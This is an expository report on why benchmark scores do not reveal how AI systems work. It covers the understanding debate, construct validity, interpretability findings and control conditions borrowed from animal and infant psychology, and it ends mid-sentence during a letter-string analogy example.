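# Benchmarks and analysis methods for finding out how non-human intelligence works

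## Why a test score does not show how a system works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use to compare systems. The score counts right answers but gives little information about the mechanism, meaning the internal steps and representations that turn an input into an output. Two systems with the same score may therefore reach their answers in quite different ways. This is especially easy to overlook in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their fluent answers can lead people to assume that they also work as humans do. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, argued that the existing methods of cognitive science could not settle whether this assumption holds. They called for new benchmarks and probing methods that would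 reveal the mechanisms of different kinds of intelligence.

### The dispute over understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer describe researchers as divided into two camps. One holds that language models already understand language, though less well than people do. It cites the quality of the text they produce and their benchmark results. Some in this camp also argue that if the meaning of a word lies in its relations to other concepts, a network that has learned those relations has learned an important part of the meaning. The other camp replies that a model learns the form of language from text but not its meaning, because it has no experience of the world that the words describe. For example, people know how a tickle makes someone laugh because they have bodies, whereas a model can only relate the word "tickle" to other words. On this view, anyone who sees understanding in a fluent chatbot has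 fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that many users believed understood them.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". These figures cover the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years, about 5% of the researchers who met that condition. Mitchell and Krakauer mistakenly attribute them to all 480 people who completed the survey. The sample leaned heavily towards the United States, where 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe.

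Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so part of the disagreement may concern the word. Agreement that a model could understand language rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. Only 36% agreed that text-only benchmarks could, even in principle, measure how far a model understands language, which is fewer than accepted that a model could learn to understand it from text. A later survey of a wider group, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected 303 complete responses from several fields, and 29% of respondents regarded the language systems of the time as intelligent. The two surveys used different questions and populations, so their results do not show a trend.

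Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the dispute to three questions:

- Is it a category error to speak of understanding in such systems at all, because they associate tokens of language only with one another and never with experience?
- Do the systems, even without physical experience, form something like the mental models that people have, and do those models improve with scale?
- If they form no such models, can very large systems of statistical correlations do the same work, or even support kinds of reasoning that people cannot carry out?

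They use "mental models" to mean concepts, which are internal models of categories, situations, events and oneself that include knowledge of what causes what. People can build such models from little data and use them to predict, to draw analogies and to consider what would have happened if things had been different. Their example is the history of astronomy. Ptolemy described the motion of the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton derived the orbits from gravity. Ptolemy's scheme also gave usable predictions, so a list of correct predictions would be a poor guide to which account an astronomer was using.

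Experiments alone are unlikely to settle whether it is a category error to say that a network understands something, because that question is largely conceptual. But whether a network forms concept-like models is at least partly an empirical question, and the answer depends on what happens between the input and the output.

### How a language model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

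The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, of which there are billions or more. Training starts from random values. At each position in a large body of text, the training program computes a loss, −log p(actual next token), which is large when the network has given the actual next token a low probability. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure does not specify how the network should predict the text. Any parameters that improve the predictions will do, whether they encode a rule of grammar, a store of frequent phrases or something nobody has named. A model's developers therefore know how they trained it but not how it arrives at a given answer.

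The network has a stack of layers, often dozens of them, between its input and output. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates these vectors. One part of a layer performs attention. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens that came before and adds a mixture of their information to the token's vector, in proportion to those weights. In "The chest was locked, so she broke it open", attention can carry information about the chest to the position of "it". Another part of the layer processes each vector separately. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input, so researchers look in the activations for traces of what the network has computed about a particular text. Anyone with access to the model can record all the activations,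 but it is hard to find out what, if anything, they stand for.

After this first stage, developers train the model further on example dialogues and people's judgements of its answers. More recently they have added training for reasoning. In a common version, the model writes a long intermediate text before it answers a mathematical or programming problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the sequences that ended in correct answers more probable. If the program checks only the answer, training does not directly reward the intermediate text for describing the model's computation accurately. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote before this kind of training became common. They judged that language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM lacked robust abstraction and causal reasoning, and applying that judgement to current systems would require new evidence. Their argument about what scores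 can establish does not depend on that judgement.

### Right answers without the intended ability

The names of benchmarks have encouraged people to interpret the results generously. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and its successor SuperGLUE contain tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Google's PaLM often matched or outperformed people on these tasks. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that using the word "understanding" in such a name assumes that a system needs humanlike understanding to do well, which is the point in dispute. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues trace how this language spread. The creators of early collections such as ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures, presented them as datasets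 for measuring accuracy on a task. MMLU-Pro's creators later described three older benchmarks as measures of general intelligence, which the creators of those benchmarks had never claimed.

A system can do well on a test without having the ability the test was designed to measure if the test items contain a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answers. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of argument comprehension, then fell to roughly chance when researchers removed telltale cues such as the word "not". The people who take or write such a test typically don't notice these patterns. Mitchell and Krakauer add that larger models can encode far more correlations, so at some scale any test might contain enough of them for a near-perfect score. This conjecture is difficult to refute, because failing to find a shortcut never proves that none exists.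 Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who infers an ability from a score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, possibly on an earlier version of the problem set. Models still have room to improve on newer tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% on its benchmark of professional and technical work.

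A system that fails most items on a test clearly lacks something, but one that passes nearly all of them may be using any of several methods, and the score no longer helps to tell which. The method matters once people rely on the system for problems unlike those in the test, where methods that gave the same answers on every test item can give different ones. Spotting a cue word is unlikely to solve a research-level mathematics problem, so the crudest shortcuts can be ruled out there, but the system may still have adapted a known proof, searched through many candidates or used an idea that a mathematician would recognise.

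### Tests designed for people

Psychologists have long inferred hidden abilities from test answers, and researchers have borrowed their tests for language models. These tests work on people partly because designers can assume that people share certain limits. For example, a law examiner can treat a student's answers to forty questions as a sample of their grasp of the subject, because no student could have memorised every question ever set. A model trained on terabytes of text may have already seen the same question, or many similar ones.

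Short-term memory raises a similar problem. In a standard test of spatial working memory, a person searches a set of boxes for hidden counters and has to remember which boxes have already yielded one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adapts this test and two others for language models. The history of the session stays in the model's input as a long written record, which replaces the memory component. The paper claims that the tests still target the same abilities. This seems reasonable for its pattern-completion puzzles, which depend less on memory. It is harder to accept for the box search, because keeping track of earlier moves is much of what makes that task difficult for a person.

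Test designers also make assumptions about strategy, meaning the method used to solve a task, whatever brain or circuitry carries it out. They often infer a strategy from a characteristic error, but a model that makes the same error as people may use a different strategy. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference on 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using text versions of 13 kinds of psychological task. In one of these, the n-back task, a participant sees a series of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. People tend to respond wrongly to lures, which match an item at a nearby but incorrect position. The models also responded more to lures than to control items, but they raised far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items that required no response. A researcher who had looked only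 for the lure effect might have inferred a humanlike memory process. Larger models were not consistently closer to people.

Sühr and colleagues state the general condition that a borrowed test has to meet. In the usual statistical model of a psychological test, the answer to item *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, αᵢ is a baseline for the item, λᵢ is the strength of the link between trait and answer, and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate these quantities from a sample of people. The test has measurement invariance across two groups if, at any given level of the trait, the answers follow the same distribution in both: F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ). If the estimates for language models differ significantly from those for people, the same total need not have the same meaning. Either the test is faulty for one of the groups or the trait itself differs, if the models have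 it at all.

A model can get human-looking scores on a personality questionnaire even if its answers do not depend on what the items say. On a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores for the main traits lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. Such questionnaires include reverse-scored items, on which agreement lowers the score. If half the items are reverse-scored, a model that answers 5 to everything receives 5 on one half and 1 on the other, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues report that researchers have observed this pattern in real models.

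Comparing people with models requires invariance, but invariance alone would not reveal a mechanism, because two different processes can produce the same distribution of answers. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with human performance can offer insight into what models can do, but they object to treating the result as a measurement of the same trait.

### What "non-human" means

In this report, an intelligence is non-human if its strategies or concepts differ from those of people. A network does not qualify just because it consists of silicon and arithmetic. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild may both carry digits from column to column, so they share that strategy despite being physically different. Two people can multiply 25 by 16 in different ways, one with the written method and the other by doubling 25 and halving 16 twice to get 100 times 4. The question is whether a system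 solves a task by a method that a person would use, with concepts that a person would recognise. The answer may well vary between tasks, even for one system.

Mitchell and Krakauer give two DeepMind systems as examples of a possible "alien" intuition. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They suggest that such systems may represent new modes of understanding, suited to different problems as species are suited to different environments. In their view, large statistical models would have the advantage on problems that require enormous quantities of recorded knowledge, and human intelligence would have it where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong.

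The examples make the idea plausible but do not establish it. A machine could also achieve superhuman results by applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently than any person, and distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the concepts themselves. Language models are an even less clear case. They learn from text that people wrote, which gives them ample opportunity to pick up human concepts, but their training rewards accurate prediction whether or not it relies on those concepts.

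Mitchell and Krakauer cite two studies of the inside of language models as promising first steps towards the methods they call for. Earlier work had decoded the properties of sentences from a model's activations. Li, Nye and Andreas's *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) extended this to the situation a text describes, such as whether a chest is empty after someone has taken the key from it. Olsson and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) started a line of work that traces a general ability to particular components of a model. The components in their study were attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

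## Stating the claim and its rivals before testing

A claim such as "this model understands physics" is too vague to test because it does not specify the version of the model, the part of physics or what would count as understanding. Two researchers could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about the claim. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for making such claims precise. It treats understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and leaves the researcher to choose an account of that relation.

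The procedure has five steps:

1. Specify the system S.
2. Specify the target T, since a system may understand English syntax but not the meanings of English words.
3. Choose a notion of understanding, including any requirements about the system's history or experience.
4. Check that the evidence fits this notion and the breadth of the claim. If it does not, narrow S or T.
5. Judge whether S understands T.

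For the first step, Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels of system:

- A **base system** is a general technique or architecture, such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models. "Do language models understand language?" is a question at this level.
- A **trained system** is a particular model with fixed parameters, such as GPT-4.
- An **embedded system** is a trained system with access to outside resources while it runs, such as a search engine or a person who guides it with prompts.
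- A **distributed system** is the model and its resources taken as one unit. The unit may understand something that none of its parts understands alone.

Suppose a model solves logic problems while a person suggests each intermediate step. The results may support a claim about the pair, or about the model when it has help, but they are poor evidence about the model alone. Similarly, one trained model's failure does not show that every transformer would fail. Some commercial chatbots pass queries to different models under a single name, so outsiders may have to limit their claims to the product as a whole.

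### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare notions of understanding with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances. EQUATION computes

d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. For 2 seconds it gives ½ × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so the table can be more accurate for the times it contains. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

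Two imaginary scientists accept these figures but draw opposite conclusions. Dr Benchmark thinks performance at least partly constitutes understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances arise. More testing on the same items would not settle their disagreement.

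Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists of internal representations, algorithms or other internal properties. Even when their answers are identical, EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. Anyone who adopts this account has to say which internal properties count and how to detect them reliably. The properties must also affect behaviour. We would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if they regularly misapplied it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded it.

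On an ability-based account, understanding consists of what a system can do. If the relevant ability is success on this one test, this account favours LOOK-UP. But researchers usually want to know about cases beyond the test. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. An ability-based account that requires generalisation therefore favours EQUATION, and researchers can tell this without inspecting either program.

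The choice of time point matters, though. An improved LOOK-UP could draw a straight line through its entries for 2 and 3 seconds. If air resistance is negligible, it would return 31.9 metres at 2.5 seconds, only about 4% more than the formula. At 10 seconds, the same line gives 216 metres and the formula gives 490, so testing at the longer time distinguishes the programs far better. In real air, however, many objects would fall less than 490 metres in 10 seconds. Success with the formula might therefore justify a claim about objects falling in a vacuum but not about falling objects in general.

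Chen and colleagues also describe two requirements that a researcher can add to either account. One concerns causal history, and would make the verdict depend on where each program came from. An image classifier's label "class 949" is about strawberries because people trained the classifier on pictures of strawberries. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, its direct connection to falling objects might support a narrow claim about those objects and settings, but hardly one about gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, although its formula suggests that real measurements shaped it somehow.

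The other possible requirement is experience. Some people doubt that anyone can understand love or grief without having felt it. This requirement does not easily distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, and researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may sometimes be needed to acquire an understanding without being part of that understanding.

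### What kind of mechanism the claim describes

A model-based claim can concern different aspects of a system. The neuroscientist David Marr separated these into three levels of analysis. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, illustrates them with his example of a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition, which follows rules: adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the items does not matter. At the algorithmic level, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors.

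A claim about a neural network's strategy belongs to the algorithmic level, and a claim about particular activations or attention components belongs to the implementation level. Evidence at one level may not settle claims at the others. Marr called the levels "nearly independent" in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), which still had four of them. He wrote that the problem generally determines the nature of the computation, while the mechanisms depend on the available hardware. A network that adds correctly has solved the same problem as the register, but it may do so without carrying digits.

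A mistaken view of the problem can also lead researchers to look for the wrong algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives language as an example. Someone who agrees with the linguist Noam Chomsky that language serves to structure thought might expect a system to build syntax trees (diagrams of grammatical structure), while someone who thinks language serves communication might find them inadequate.

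Researchers at least know that language models are trained to predict text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that used this to predict that the models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is should make no difference. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, which people write less often. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

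Those figures describe a model from 2023 and may not hold for current ones. They show how analysing the problem can produce a prediction that would not follow from ordinary counting. They don't identify which algorithm GPT-4 uses, since several could favour common answers. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), explanations at the algorithmic and implementation levels still fall far short of covering everything language models do.

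### Three tiers of understanding, and the objections

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) develops a model-based account of understanding for language models. It starts from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, then distinguishes three tiers of understanding according to what a model connects.

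- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. It depends on features, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for properties of the input. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also involve keeping track of changes, as in a network that follows the board in the game Othello.
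- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. The network carries out the rule with a circuit, a group of components that work together on one computation. The main example is a small network that first memorised sums in clock-like arithmetic and later learned to compute them.

The attention components that Olsson and colleagues studied, which continue patterns, do not reach the third tier because their procedure does not connect facts. Beckmann and Queloz regard them as a step towards it because the components apply the same procedure to any content.

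One objection is that a feature may merely correlate with what it supposedly represents, because any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a representation must also help to cause the behaviour it explains. Researchers at Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, and it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the output, but we learn less from such an extreme setting about the feature's role in ordinary use.

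Another objection compares neural networks with climate models. A suitable classifier could detect jet streams in a climate simulation, yet nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer with the Othello network. Researchers could read the board from its activations with a simple method, the network's internal representation was arranged partly like the board, and changing that representation altered the network's moves. The effect on moves does not by itself distinguish the network from a climate model, because changing the simulated winds would also change the simulated weather. The reply must depend more on the form of the representation and how the network uses it to choose moves.

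Critics have also described language models as combinations of heuristics or program templates that cannot discover new principles after training. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the circuits they discuss are fixed once training ends. They call this crystallised understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, which would let a system find a new principle while working on a problem. In their view, a template can still embody a grasp of structure. Researchers who claim that a system has principled understanding should therefore say whether they mean only principles learned in training. Evidence for fluid understanding has to come from tests of that system.

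Beckmann and Queloz raise what may be the most serious difficulty for their own account. A language model typically uses several mechanisms at once, some general and some shallow, which they call a "motley mix". For example, researchers studying how a model reasons with syllogisms found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content could overwhelm it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better able to override them and to look for a few principles that explain many cases. Finding a principled circuit therefore shows that a model has the mechanism, but we need further evidence to show that the model relies on it for a given class of problems.

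### Whether the test measures the target

The fourth step of Chen and colleagues' procedure, matching evidence to the claim, depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. An inference from the score to the phenomenon can fail at any of these points.

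Several kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. Content validity is whether the items cover all the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance. Convergent and discriminant validity are whether scores correlate with tests of similar abilities and not with tests of different ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give consistent scores and still leave out part of what it is meant to measure.

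To find out how benchmark designers deal with these issues, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and screening reduced these to 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, which 29 experts reviewed. They found that:

- 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
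- 12.3% took their items only from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results;
- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.

The last figure is generous, because the reviewers counted papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

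Reusing existing questions can unintentionally narrow what a benchmark measures. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues note that success on these questions would not predict success with larger numbers. GSM8K has a different problem because its questions require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but want a clearer argument from anyone who treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning. They recommend testing such additional skills separately.

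### From one claim to four hypotheses

The claim "the model understands falling objects" is easier to test if the researcher lists other ways the model could produce the same right answers. Suppose the claim is about one trained model, working without tools, and objects that fall from rest without air resistance. At least four hypotheses could explain a high score on a multiple-choice test.

| Hypothesis | How the model gets its answers | Prediction |
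|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | It retrieves distances that appeared in its training text | It succeeds with textbook values, such as 2 seconds on Earth, and fails with unusual ones |
| Shortcut | It follows a pattern in the items, such as the correct option usually being the longest | Its accuracy drops to chance when the tester removes the pattern, even on easy questions |
| Many local rules | It uses separate rules for different ranges or situations | It succeeds with new values in familiar ranges and makes sudden errors outside them |
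| One compact rule | It computes ½gt² for any values of g and t | It succeeds with any time and any strength of gravity |

A question about an invented planet could distinguish between several of these explanations. If g is 7.3 metres per second squared and the object falls for 2.37 seconds, the answer is 20.5 metres, which is unlikely to appear in any textbook. Asking for a number instead of offering options also prevents the model from using an option's length as a clue. A model that computes the formula should succeed, and one that relies only on stored answers or option length should fail.

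A failure could still mean either that the model doesn't have the rule or that it applied the rule and made a mistake in the multiplication. To separate these explanations, the tester can add a control condition, a version of the test in which a rival explanation predicts a different result. Here the control could be the bare calculation ½ × 7.3 × 2.37². A model that gets this right but fails the question about the planet probably has trouble with the physics. If it fails both, it may have the rule but be unable to do the arithmetic, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

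Success is not conclusive either, because a large enough set of local rules can match a compact rule on any finite list of questions. Researchers may therefore need to examine the mechanism as well as the behaviour. More than one compact rule can also fit the same answers. Galileo observed that a falling object covers distances in the proportion 1 : 3 : 5 in successive seconds. A program that adds up these odd numbers gets 4.9 × (1 + 3 + 5) = 44.1 metres for 3 seconds, the same result as the formula. A question about 2.5 seconds would distinguish the two unless the program could divide the time into smaller units.

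The hypotheses can also be true together, as the motley mix suggests. Merullo and colleagues separated some of the mechanisms inside language models, in a study that Beckmann and Queloz describe. They estimated how much small changes to different components of a model's weights increased its loss, averaged over many inputs. Removing the components with little average effect suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning. A test that mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions may therefore combine the results of different mechanisms in one score.

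It helps to write down the predictions before running the test. Otherwise a researcher who believes in the compact rule can count every success as support and blame every failure on arithmetic errors, and a sceptic can explain each success with a new shortcut.

### The category-error objection

Some critics think the claim is confused, no matter how precisely anyone states it. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a scholar who argued that intelligence and agency "are the wrong categories" for language models and compared the models to libraries and encyclopedias. A library may contain the answer to every question on a physics exam, but it would be odd to ask whether it understands physics.

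In Chen and colleagues' terms, this objection can be read as a requirement about history or experience. Those who make it then have to say what kind of contact with the world is necessary. Some philosophers argue that language models are connected to strawberries indirectly, through the people who wrote about the fruit. Their opponents require bodily senses or an intention to communicate. A critic who requires experience can consistently deny that any benchmark result or finding about activations proves understanding, but others need not accept the account of understanding on which that conclusion depends.

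Researchers can test whether a model is like a library without using the word "understanding". A library can supply only the distances its books contain, so if a model can work out a distance on an invented planet, it does more than retrieve stored answers. A critic could accept this and still deny that the model understands anything, because a pocket calculator also produces results that nobody has written down.

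## Behavioural tests that tell rival strategies apart

Once a researcher has listed the strategies that could explain a system's right answers, they can then look for questions on which those strategies would produce different answers. Psychologists who study animals and infants have long experience with this, because their subjects cannot explain what they are doing. Their control conditions usually change or remove one thing that a rival strategy needs and keep the rest of the task the same.

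### Controls in the study of animals and infants

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend these methods to people who test language models. The preprint of *Position* describes a 1967 study in which chimpanzees saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick the same picture from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time. A person would solve this task with one rule, choosing the picture that matches, but control conditions showed that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which situation. Pigeons in a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures but switched to a general rule when there were several hundred. The same kind of subject can therefore use different strategies depending on how many examples it has seen.

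Removing one clue can introduce another. Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so the monkeys could have compared the total dark area instead. The researchers held that area constant, but then pictures with more shapes had smaller ones. They had to vary the sizes as well, and eventually used seven sets of pictures, each of which blocked a different way of succeeding without judging number.

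The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany who answered questions by tapping his hoof. He appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards. Observers suspected that his trainer was secretly giving him answers, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was absent, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. Testing Hans without his trainer ruled out a trick by the trainer, but not help from whoever asked the questions instead.

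The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested this second possibility. He found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Neither change should matter to a horse that can add. Pfungst concluded that people's expressions changed slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and that Hans used this as his cue to stop. The questioners did not know they were giving these signals, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

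A dispute about infants lasted much longer. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues put on a puppet show for babies in which a round "climber" tried and failed to get up a hill. In one episode a "helper" pushed it to the top, and in another a "hinderer" pushed it back down. Given the chance to reach for one of the two, almost all the babies chose the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In control conditions that tested for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement, the babies showed no clear preference.

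In 2012, Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber also bounced when it reached the top, so the babies might simply have liked the bouncing. They tested three versions of the show, for which the two explanations make different predictions:

| When the climber bounces | Prediction if infants prefer helpers | Prediction if infants prefer bouncing |
|---|---|---|
| At the top, after being helped | Helper | Helper |
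| At the bottom, after being hindered | Helper | Hinderer |
| In both episodes | Helper | No preference |

The babies' choices followed the bouncing. Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments, which suggested that small changes in Scarf's version may have kept the babies from seeing that the climber was trying to reach the top, and so from recognising the help. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories reported repeating the experiment with many more infants and finding no significant preference for either puppet. This is strong evidence against the 2007 finding, so there may never have been a preference for the two sides to explain.

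### Six principles and a procedure

Melanie Mitchell tells both stories in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. She uses them to illustrate six principles, which Mitchell also published as an article in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Each applies mainly to one step in designing a test:

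| Principle | Step | What it asks of the tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Be aware of your own anthropomorphic biases | Stating the claim | Do not assume that fluent or correct answers come from a humanlike process |
| 2. Be sceptical of all hypotheses, including your own, and design controls | Listing the rivals | Look for a condition in which another strategy would give a different result |
| 3. Create new variations of the items | Writing the test | Change features that should not matter to the ability |
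| 4. Be curious about mechanisms | Interpreting successes | Look for signs of how the system reached its right answers |
| 5. Consider performance and competence | Interpreting failures | Check whether an unrelated demand of the task caused the failure |
| 6. Analyse types of failure and embrace negative results | Analysing and publishing | Ask which strategy would produce each error, and publish results that contradict the hypothesis |

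In practice, a test that separates two strategies can follow five steps:

1. **Name the rival strategy.** It has to be specific enough to predict answers. "Pattern matching" is too vague, but "uses every number in the question" is not.
2. **Find an item on which it predicts a different answer.**
3. **Vary the surface features**, such as names, symbols and the order of the options.
4. **Repeat the runs.**
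5. **Give the same items to people.**

Mitchell's 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* contains a good example of the second step. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A system that uses every number it sees may subtract the five small kiwis and answer 185. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained such irrelevant details.

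Some models favour a multiple-choice option because of its position. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* notes this bias and presents each question with three options six times, once in every possible order. A model's answer can also change between runs, because software usually picks tokens partly at random. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gives each task to the models ten times. Repeating a question shows how stable the answer is, but it doesn't replace testing different questions.

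Testing people helps check whether the test items are valid. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), used human results to check their new items in this way. If people can't solve an item either, a model's failure on it is little evidence of whether the model reasons as they do.

### A cue word in place of an argument

Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) is the source of the BERT result described earlier. Each item in their test has a claim, a reason and two possible "warrants", only one of which connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that all of them do. In its best run, BERT chose the right warrant 77% of the time, only three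 percentage points below the average for people without training in the task.

The rival strategy was to look for words such as "not", which appeared more often in the right warrants. Niven and Kao first removed the claim and the reason, so that BERT saw only the two warrants. The right warrant depends on the rest of the argument, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but BERT still reached 71% in its best run. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant about redirecting becomes the right one. Every warrant was now right once and wrong once, so BERT could no longer use its wording alone to tell whether it was right. BERT's accuracy fell to about 50%.

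BERT dates from 2018, and the result is not evidence about current models. But removing the information that a question depends on is still an easy and useful control. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025) reports a similar control. Eight language models did at least as well as Dutch children aged 7 to 12 on analogies such as "body is to feet as table is to what?" The models could also solve many items when given only the third word, presumably because "table" suggests "legs" by itself. The study concludes that the models relied heavily on association, as young children do, but that association did not fully explain their results and they made different errors from the children.

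### Letter strings in an unfamiliar alphabet

The longest-running dispute of this kind about language models concerns letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s to study how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

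The obvious rival is that GPT-3 depended on the familiar order of the alphabet, which appears everywhere in its training text. To separate the two, a tester can specify a new order. Suppose that b and u have changed places, so that the alphabet begins a u c d e, and b now comes between t and v. The example is now a u c d → a u c e. The last letter, d, has moved one step along to e. Applying this change to i j k l gives i j k m, but that is a poor test item because the ordinary alphabet gives the same answer. With q r s t, the strategies come apart:

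| Strategy | Answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the new alphabet | q r s b |
| Replace it with the next one in the ordinary alphabet | q r s u |
| Replace the last letter with e, as in the example | q r s e |

How strongly an answer favours strategy A over strategy B depends on the ratio

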